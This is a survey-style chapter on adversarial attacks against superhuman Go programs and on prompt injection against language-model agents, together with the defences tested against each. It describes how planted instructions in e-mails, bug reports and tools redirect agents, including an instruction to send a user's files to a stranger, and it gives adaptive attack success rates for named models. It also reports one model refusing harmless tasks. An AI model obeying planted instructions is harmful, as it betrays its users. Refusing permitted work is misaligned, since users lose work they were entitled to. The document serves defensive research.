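Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that weakness by training adversaries against a frozen KataGo network from June 2022. They released their first results later that year. Their adversary could ask KataGo's network how it would play in any position, but it could not see the network's parameters. Three features of the training mattered:

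1. The adversary started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains by self-play assumes that its opponent thinks as it does, which would have been a mistake here.
3. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

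A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the exact scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

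A new adversary, trained against the patched KataGo, found the cyclic attack. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would. But it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

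The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, where the network already plays well beyond human strength. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary and the network beats amateurs, so the three form another cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

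### Practising on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. KataGo then played both sides and could learn who was really winning. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players sent in more examples. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary.

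Then the researchers resumed the adversary's training, this time against defended networks. Tseng and colleagues report that this brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, for 8% of the computing used for the defence. It won less often when KataGo searched more. The table shows the main cyclic attacks on successive networks. Computing is in GPU-days, meaning days of work by one V100 graphics processor, and includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one was built from:

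| KataGo network | Adversary's computing | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

None of the later adversaries did as well as the first, so the defence had some effect. But KataGo doesn't seem to have become steadily harder to beat. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training on attack positions as the May 2023 network, yet it lost to its adversary more often.

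In February 2024 the developers again fixed the attack they knew about, this time by adding positions from the attacks on the December network to the training data. At 4,096 visits, the December adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days against the new network, and it learned to make the ring bigger.

The attack with the bigger ring also worked against the December network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained against that network had won 27%, so the earlier test had understated the weakness.

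### An unwanted gift

To look for attacks other than the cyclic one, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the original, before it had learned the cyclic attack. Against this new adversary, the December network gave away stones for no reason.

Most rule sets forbid a move that recreates an earlier position. The adversary arranges its stones so that one of its groups is nearly dead. KataGo then plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo would next need to capture one back, but that would recreate an earlier position, so the move is illegal and the adversary's group survives. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and giving up the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

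This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, using an adversary trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo. Its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a commentary on the games, reports that Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at a single visit but failed at 256 and 512. The suggested reason is that the attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to offer the gift, but not enough to find what happens next. After the developers added examples to KataGo's training, the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits.

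### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers were responding to one attack at a time, with positions chosen by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the contest, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary:

1. The defender plays 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, which is frozen, and the rest against itself.
2. When the defender stops improving, the researchers freeze it and train the adversary further against it.
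3. They repeat both steps, for nine rounds in all.

Unlike the simpler agents that Guo and colleagues had retrained in rounds, each Go defender could beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, probably because games from earlier rounds stayed in its training data. With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was a poor Go player.

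The adversaries kept finding new versions of the same attack by changing the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. A person can beat all these versions in the same way, but each new one worked on a defender that had learned to stop the previous one.

The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the adversary took 26% as much compute as training the defender.

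The ninth adversary beat the defenders from all nine rounds, even when they searched a lot. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds had done badly once the defender had 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary's success suggests that they had probably just trained badly. If the experiment had stopped after the eighth round, the defence might have seemed to be finally working.

A real attacker would not have access to all the intermediate defenders, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against only the final one. The first started from the same early stage as the gift adversary and had not yet learned to attack rings, but it learned an unusual way to do so. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture and gets the defender to build a ring with gaps in it. The gaps are normally safe, because if the adversary plays on one side, the defender can connect on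 the other. At the end, the adversary threatens a gap and the defender connects, which leaves the ring with only one liberty, so the adversary can capture it. The defender could have saved the ring by making any of several captures instead.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, using just under 5% of the defender's compute. At 4,096 visits, it won 4%. The other adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

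The drop at 4,096 visits is encouraging, but it may partly reflect these two adversaries' training. Both had stopped improving by the end of it, and neither had practised against more than 512 visits. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked against heavy search. The ninth adversary could win at 65,536 visits, so the weakness was still there.

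The defence also made the agent somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network beat the final defender in 66% of games at 4,096 visits, a gap of about 107 rating points. The defender was still rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, so few users would notice the difference.

### A different kind of network

The vulnerability may have come from the type of network. KataGo and the other programs that lost to the attack use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. A large ring of stones might not fit inside any one neighbourhood. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch.

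The new player was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search, but it won two of its three games against professionals. The original adversary had never played against anything like it and still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the new player, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where Tseng and colleagues estimate that the player is slightly better than any human.

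A position on an 11-by-11 board shows that the mistake depends on the ring. Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone and broke the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also corrected the mistake in this position, and at 2,048 visits the transformer evaluated the original board correctly.

The extra training for this attack took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the 563 that the transformer player had used to learn the game. That share is high more because the player had trained so briefly than because it was well defended. Tseng and colleagues also mention a separate experiment with a mixture of the two network types, which handled a set of cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable.

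### What the computing figures mean

Defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The ratio is still about 15 without the ninth adversary, which served only as a test because no defender trained against it.

This is the most encouraging result for defenders in these experiments. If producing attacks is the slow part, a faster way to produce them would let a defender practise against many more. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, though nobody knows how large it would need to be.

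The other encouraging sign is that new attacks became harder to train. Wang and colleagues noticed this with the first defended KataGo, where each percentage point of win rate took more training than before. The results for the nine-round defender were more mixed. At 4,096 visits, neither of the two separately trained adversaries ever did well. But at 256 visits, the first of them was winning more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary had needed to exploit the undefended network. The extra protection therefore depended on giving the defender plenty of time to search.

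The attackers' percentages are small partly because the final defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 used to train the 2022 network to play Go. The defence, including every adversary that the defender practised against, added about 6,600. The adversary that won 81% of games used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the total but 21% of the amount added for the defence.

Even 21% of the defender's training compute is a small amount for an attacker to need. Anyone with as much compute as the defender used can train an equally good player and win half the games by normal play, so an attack is only interesting if it needs much less. Tseng and colleagues use the compute an attack needs as one of their measures of robustness, and all the KataGo defences did poorly on it.

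Another test was whether a person with ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, would do better than the program. The defences failed this test completely. An amateur can defend against the cyclic attacks by capturing the group in the middle, and against the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

Training an agent against a known trick works well and costs the developer little if users have only learned that trick from the internet, but it offers much less protection against someone who has a few hundred GPU-days to search for another.

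### Why rings keep working

David Wu thinks the network has learned a way of counting liberties that fails when stones form a ring. For example, a program that passed a running count from stone to stone would count some liberties twice if the chain led back to its start. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a reader objected that KataGo can solve other problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his theory, because KataGo solves them when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. The 11-by-11 position also fits his theory.

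Wang and colleagues found some traces of the fault inside the network. They compared its activity on two positions, one with a ring and one without, that differed by a single stone. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but in the 26th a few channels differed sharply. Training on attack positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the program never unlearned the mistake, despite playing millions of games against itself, because self-play left it stuck in a local equilibrium. If both players rate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so the mistake never leads to a loss. In the team's experiments, the transformer and a small convolutional network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as self-play made them stronger.

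The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The vulnerable programs all appear to share a general training method, and the transformer experiment makes the network type an unlikely cause. But the programs also share other things, and Tseng and colleagues accept that the cause could be deep learning more generally. To find out, somebody would have to train an equally strong Go program in another way and attack it.

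The defences may have failed to generalise because the attacks varied too little. Once an adversary had found one kind of ring that worked, training did not reward it for finding others, so nine rounds produced only a handful of kinds. Wu makes a related point in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of these experiments. Rings can differ in size, in the liberties of each group involved and in whether the group inside is alive, which makes for an enormous number of combinations. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but what KataGo learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings, so it has to learn about rings largely from ring positions, which come up in fewer than one game in a hundred.

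People seem to need only one or two examples, because they understand that a ring is still a group with a certain number of liberties. With more examples, KataGo may eventually learn this too, but so far it has mostly learned about particular rings.

Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways forward besides collecting more attacks. One is to disturb the network's internal activity during training instead of searching for real moves that cause it to make mistakes, which might take much less computation. Others are to train against a population of opponents or to use methods designed to reach an equilibrium, one of which has worked in the board game Stratego. A defender could also keep learning while under attack, which would make the adversaries' task harder, but Littman's warning about agents that keep learning would apply.

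### Newer networks

No published study appears to have trained new adversaries against the KataGo networks released in 2025 and 2026, so how well they resist attack is unknown. Changes in size and design since the tested networks could matter. KataGo's news page announced a much larger network in April 2026 and the first official transformer networks in July, with plans to use transformers for self-play too. These networks are stronger than all earlier ones, but the 2022 network was already far stronger than any human when it lost 97% of its games to the adversary. In a 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says Go programs still struggle with some positions, including circular groups.

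## Language-model agents and planted instructions, from 2024

Unlike a Go program, which only has to respond to stones on a board, an agent built on a language model reads web pages, e-mails and files that strangers have written, and any of these can contain instructions. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that receives instructions from its developer and its user, picks a tool such as a web search, and adds the result to a single running text. The model then uses all of that text to choose its next step. Markers show where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to treat those parts differently.

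In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting an instruction where the agent will read it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's e-mails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The agent has read the e-mail correctly and its picture of the world is accurate, but the e-mail biases its idea of what the user wants. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident outside the laboratory in which a coding agent read the title of a bug report and then ran an attacker's code.

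The agent needs the e-mails to write the summary, so it can't protect itself by refusing to read anything suspicious. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it.

### Training on a fixed set of attacks

Training a model only to be helpful teaches it to follow instructions but does little to teach it to ignore planted ones. Chen and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Their undefended model, Qwen3.6-27B, obeyed stock planted instructions in 26.9% of cases.

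Meta-SecAlign, a defence from 2025, trains a model on simulated attacks. Each exercise contains a question and some accompanying text, and the developers use a fixed template to insert an instruction from another exercise into that text. The model learns to prefer a response that answers the user's question over one that follows the planted instruction. This training reduced the 26.9% figure to 2.2%.

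The template is a fixed adversary, though. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against these attacks. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Two other defences trained on existing attacks, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed every time. The attacks also got past Data Sentinel every time, even though this detector was trained with a minimax objective.

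Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers working on image classifiers had found years earlier that training on attacks prepared in advance did not generalise. The classifiers gained real robustness only when a program searched for new attacks during training, and then only against the kind of attack it searched for.

How badly a defence fails also depends on what the attacker can see. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to attack, allowing it up to 260 attempts per task. Stock attacks failed outright against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, while the learned attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time. That is far below the 96% reached by the search of Nasr and colleagues, but their search had access to the victim's full output, which this attacker lacked.

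### What SecPO changes

Chen and colleagues trace Meta-SecAlign's weakness partly to its training objective. Let $x'$ be an input with a planted instruction, $y_w$ the right answer and $y_l$ the answer that obeys the attacker. Training tries to increase the margin

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x')}{\pi(y_l\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, undefended model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The margin measures how much more strongly the new model prefers the right answer than the original did. Each exercise pushes the model with a strength proportional to $1/(1+e^m)$, so the push fades as the margin grows.

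The original model is easy to beat because it often favors the wrong answer when the input contains a planted instruction. SecPO replaces $x'$ in the second term with $x$, the same input without that instruction. The new model then has to favor the right answer as strongly as the original did when it was not under attack.

Suppose the original model's log ratio is 20 on the clean input and −20 on the poisoned one, and training has raised the new model's log ratio on the poisoned input to 0, making the two answers equally likely. Under the old objective, $m=0.1\times(0+20)=2$, and the push has dropped to 12% of its maximum. Under SecPO, $m=0.1\times(0-20)=-2$, and the push is still at 88%.

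SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each exercise, an attacking model proposes eight planted instructions in each of 30 rounds, and a judging model scores how well each one works on the current version of the defender. The defender then trains on the best of the 240. Chen and colleagues did this for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. To save computing, they trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the attacks already found against the small one, so this is another case of training on a fixed set.

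The table separates the two changes. It gives attack success rates on simple instruction-following exercises, counting an exercise as lost if any of up to 800 attempts succeeded:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks found during training | Qwen3.6-27B, reused attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Stronger attacks, old objective | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Stronger attacks, SecPO objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

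The stronger attacks helped the small model more, perhaps because they targeted its own weaknesses. With the new objective, the two models ended up almost equally robust.

The AgentDojo results are more relevant to real agents. The adaptive test covered 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, again with up to 800 attempts at each:

| Qwen3.6-27B | Stock attacks | Adaptive attacks |
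|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Against adaptive attacks, Meta-SecAlign was hardly better than no defence, while SecPO failed in only seven of the 80 cases. SecPO was trained only on instruction-following exercises and never on agent tasks, so its resistance carried over to a new setting. Without attacks, it completed 90.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the undefended model.

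Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a new adversary against each model. With ten attempts per exercise, the adversaries beat the large Meta-SecAlign model 94.0% of the time and the SecPO model 1.8%. Each adversary had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

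$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.5% over 100 attempts and 55% over 800. A defence that looks nearly perfect when tested with one attempt per task can therefore fail more often than not against an attacker who keeps trying.

An 8.8% success rate within 800 attempts corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 8,700 per attempt, and 78.8% corresponds to about 1 in 500. These equivalents are rough, because an adaptive attacker learns from its failures and some tasks are easier to attack than others. If every attempt on every task had the same chance of success, about half of the successes against SecPO would have taken more than roughly 390 attempts, but half took 96 or fewer. A few tasks were apparently easy to break and the rest very hard, so doubling the attempts would probably add fewer successes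 than a constant chance would imply. This is a guess, because there were only seven successes.

Even if a company blocks a sender after a few suspicious e-mails, the attacker can still practise on a private copy of an openly available model. Practice is also cheap, as the average successful attack on the SecPO model cost $34.90 in fees for the models used.

### An attacker that changes during training

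The reused attacks in SecPO's larger run could not respond to anything the defender learned. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, let the attacks and the defender change together. Their method, CoDeL, works as follows:

1. The defender first learns from recorded runs in which an agent either meets no attack or ignores one and carries on with its task.
2. An attacking program, the prober, searches for planted instructions that still work on the current defender.
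3. The defender returns to the moment just after it read one of these instructions and produces several alternative next steps.
4. Each step receives one score for safety and another for progress on the user's task, and the defender learns to favour the better steps.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for ten rounds.

The prober keeps a record of what it has tried. It gives each line of attack the value

$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}}\times\text{delay}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\text{attempts}}},$$

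where $N$ counts the attempts on that line and its alternatives together. The delay, between 0 and 1, measures how long the agent continues to behave normally before it starts serving the attacker. The first term favours attacks that work and take effect late. The second keeps the prober from neglecting lines it has rarely tried.

The defender's scores are:

| Result | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
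| Good | +2 for refusing the planted instruction | +1.2 for advancing the user's task |
| Middling | −0.5 if the response is unclear | −0.15 for no progress |
| Bad | −8 for obeying | −2.5 for wasting the step |

A badly formatted action also carries a penalty of up to 0.5. A defender that refuses the attacker and continues its work earns 3.2, while one that refuses but wastes the step gets −0.5, so a defender cannot score well by giving up on the task.

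The −8 penalty has less influence than its size suggests, because the program rescales each score before adding it to the others. It subtracts the average over the alternative responses and divides by their standard deviation. If half of the responses obey the planted instruction and half refuse, their safety scores become −1 and +1, whether the penalty is −8 or −80. Safety and progress therefore end up with similar weight. To preserve ordinary usefulness, a quarter of the training prompts contain no attack.

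During training, the prober's success rate fell from 29.4% in the first round to 3.2% in the last. When Yang and colleagues froze the defender instead, the prober's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the prober was a capable attacker. When they replaced the prober with stock attacks, the defender learned faster, and the attacks' success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually to zero. But in the final test on AgentDojo, the agent trained on stock attacks still obeyed 9.7% of planted instructions, compared with 4.2% for the full method. The undefended model, Qwen2.5-7B, obeyed 36.4%.

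When there was no attack, the full method also raised the share of tasks completed from 63.2% to 77.9%. The defender had trained on AgentDojo, so some of this gain may come from practice with the benchmark's tools. Without the progress score, the share dropped to 57.4%.

On two other sets of attacks, which adapt to the target agent, CoDeL's rates were 8.1% and 12.4%, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. CoDeL did better on both, but its advantage on the second set is modest given how much complexity it adds.

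### Variety counts for more than success

An attacker that learns by reinforcement can find one trick and repeat it, and the defender then learns only to resist that trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such attackers, each trained against a frozen copy of the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39%. A separate defender then trained on each attacker's successful attacks. The defender trained against PISmith, the more successful attacker, was weaker. In the worst of three tests with unfamiliar attacks, it failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other. This pattern held in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

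PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for successful attacks that differ from its earlier ones. A language model sorts the successes into strategies, and another rates from 0 to 1 how well the known strategies explain each new attack. The bonus is one minus that rating, so rewording an old attack gets almost no bonus. A defender that learned from these attacks in the same way failed 20.0% of the time. A lack of variety may also have limited the Go defences.

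The defender in PIPETTE trains after the attacker has finished, so the two don't evolve together as in CoDeL. It earns a reward of 1 only if it completes the user's task and ignores the planted instruction. That reward doesn't tell it which part of a long run went wrong, so the full method also scores each word (strictly, each token) $y$ in its response:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid\text{told to ignore the planted instruction})}{\pi(y\mid\text{told to follow it})}.$$

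A word gets a positive score if the same model would be more likely to use it when warned about the attack. Qwen3-4B originally completed 61.9% of attack-free tasks. This fell to 59.8% after training with only the outcome reward, but rose to 65.0% with the full method.

On Qwen3.6-27B, the full method reduced the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack from 70% to 5%. The test had only 40 cases, so two attacks succeeded. SecPO's rate was higher, at 8.8%, but its test was harder, allowing 800 attempts instead of 248 and using a much larger attacking model.

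### Commercial models

OpenAI has trained attackers and defenders together on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used about as much computing power to train their attacker as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of one of its main models. Training rewarded the attacker for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting and finishing the task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders led it to look for each one's weaknesses.

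GPT-5.6 then trained on attacks from GPT-Red. In an exercise built from the scenarios of a 2025 attack competition, GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded less than 4% of the time. The model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on attacks and types of task that the developers had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues say the problem is far from solved. GPT-Red could try out its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the exercise but had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

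Chen and colleagues collected adaptive attack results for other commercial models on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 98.5% |

The Claude figures come from different tasks and a different number of attempts, so they can't be ranked against the others. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is large, and OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can be very good at its tasks and still follow planted instructions from almost any attacker who keeps trying.

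OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests and reported further progress. Some of that progress may have made agents less useful. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to change their plans according to what they read, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Much of the shortfall came from Opus refusing harmless tasks.

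### Attackers with less obvious goals

A defence can learn to reject instructions unrelated to the user's request and still accept ones that seem to be part of it. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, give the example of an agent that writes a workshop announcement from some notes. An attacker might want the agent to print a slogan instead, or to write the announcement with the wrong starting time.

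Attacks with a standard set of off-topic goals succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model in 3.2% of cases. The rate was 36.7% when the goal was a plausible but incorrect answer and 18.4% when it was a harmful addition or change. The attacker had three attempts each time and did not adapt to the model. All seven models in the study did worse against these two kinds of goals than against the standard ones.

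An attack's timing can matter as much as its goal. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would do several sensible things before it did anything wrong, but kept the attackers' goals the same. Meta-SecAlign's failure rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8%, and that of TSGuard, a detector, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

### Resisting and accepting persuasion

An attacker may not need to give an instruction. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to turn to misleading information, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to decide for itself that a harmful step is necessary. An agent can't reject all information from strangers, since much of it is true and useful.

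Agents that discuss a question with each other have the same difficulty. Unlike the shapers that exploit how a learner updates, a persuasive agent can mislead another within one conversation. But the persuasive agent may also be right. Suppose an agent starts with the right answer in half of its discussions, and its partner always argues for the other answer. The agent will end up right half the time whether it never changes its mind or always gives in, so it can do better only by judging the arguments.

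*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) tested this on a balanced set of true and false challenges. Models trained only to resist became better at keeping correct answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections. Models trained only to accept persuasion had the opposite problem. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy.

The effect also appeared in teams. When a strong model (Llama 3.1 70B) discussed questions with a weaker one (Llama 3.1 8B), the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first. Training only to resist persuasion or only to accept it did not fix this, but training that balanced the two made the team accurate in either order.

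A low attack success rate alone does not show that an adversary-trained agent can tell manipulation from correct information, because an agent that ignored everything it heard would have a perfect record against manipulators. Tests therefore also need to include cases in which the outside party is right, and few of the security tests do.

### Limiting what the agent may do

Training makes a successful manipulation less likely. Another approach is to reduce the harm it can do. Suppose an assistant can spend up to $10,000 from its user's account, and a determined attacker has an 8.8% chance of taking control of the assistant. The expected loss is $880. If somebody finds a better attack and the chance rises to 78.8%, the expected loss rises to $7,880. With a total spending limit of $100, the expected losses would be $8.80 and $78.80. The limit still helps if the training fails, as long as the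 attacker can't change it. The drawback is that the user has to approve every purchase that would exceed the limit.

A stricter method, CaMeL, separates planning from reading. One model writes a plan using only the user's request, and another reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. If the plan is complete before the agent reads any of that text, a planted instruction can't add a step to it, however persuasive it is.

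He and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with five kinds of stock attack. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.5% to 37.1%. PIPETTE did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 0.5% and 57.9% of tasks completed. However, stock attacks are the easiest test for a trained model, and CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

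A fixed plan is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. An agent asked to replace a pair of shoes only if their rating is below 4.0, for example, has to read the rating before it knows whether to buy anything. Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks like this. The defences that restrict actions could enforce strict boundaries, but some cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. None of the eight combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

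Chen and colleagues recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. They note that sandboxes have failed too. A second layer still helps if it often stops attacks that get past the first.

Limiting an agent's permissions can't prevent harm that it does within its ordinary job. An agent that diagnoses patients, for example, needs no extra permission to give a wrong diagnosis. Chen and colleagues looked at 481 cases in which the attacker's goal was similarly close to the user's task, including one where the planted text asked for a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. The undefended model followed the planted instructions in 58.8% of these cases, Meta-SecAlign in 55.1% and SecPO in 12.3%.
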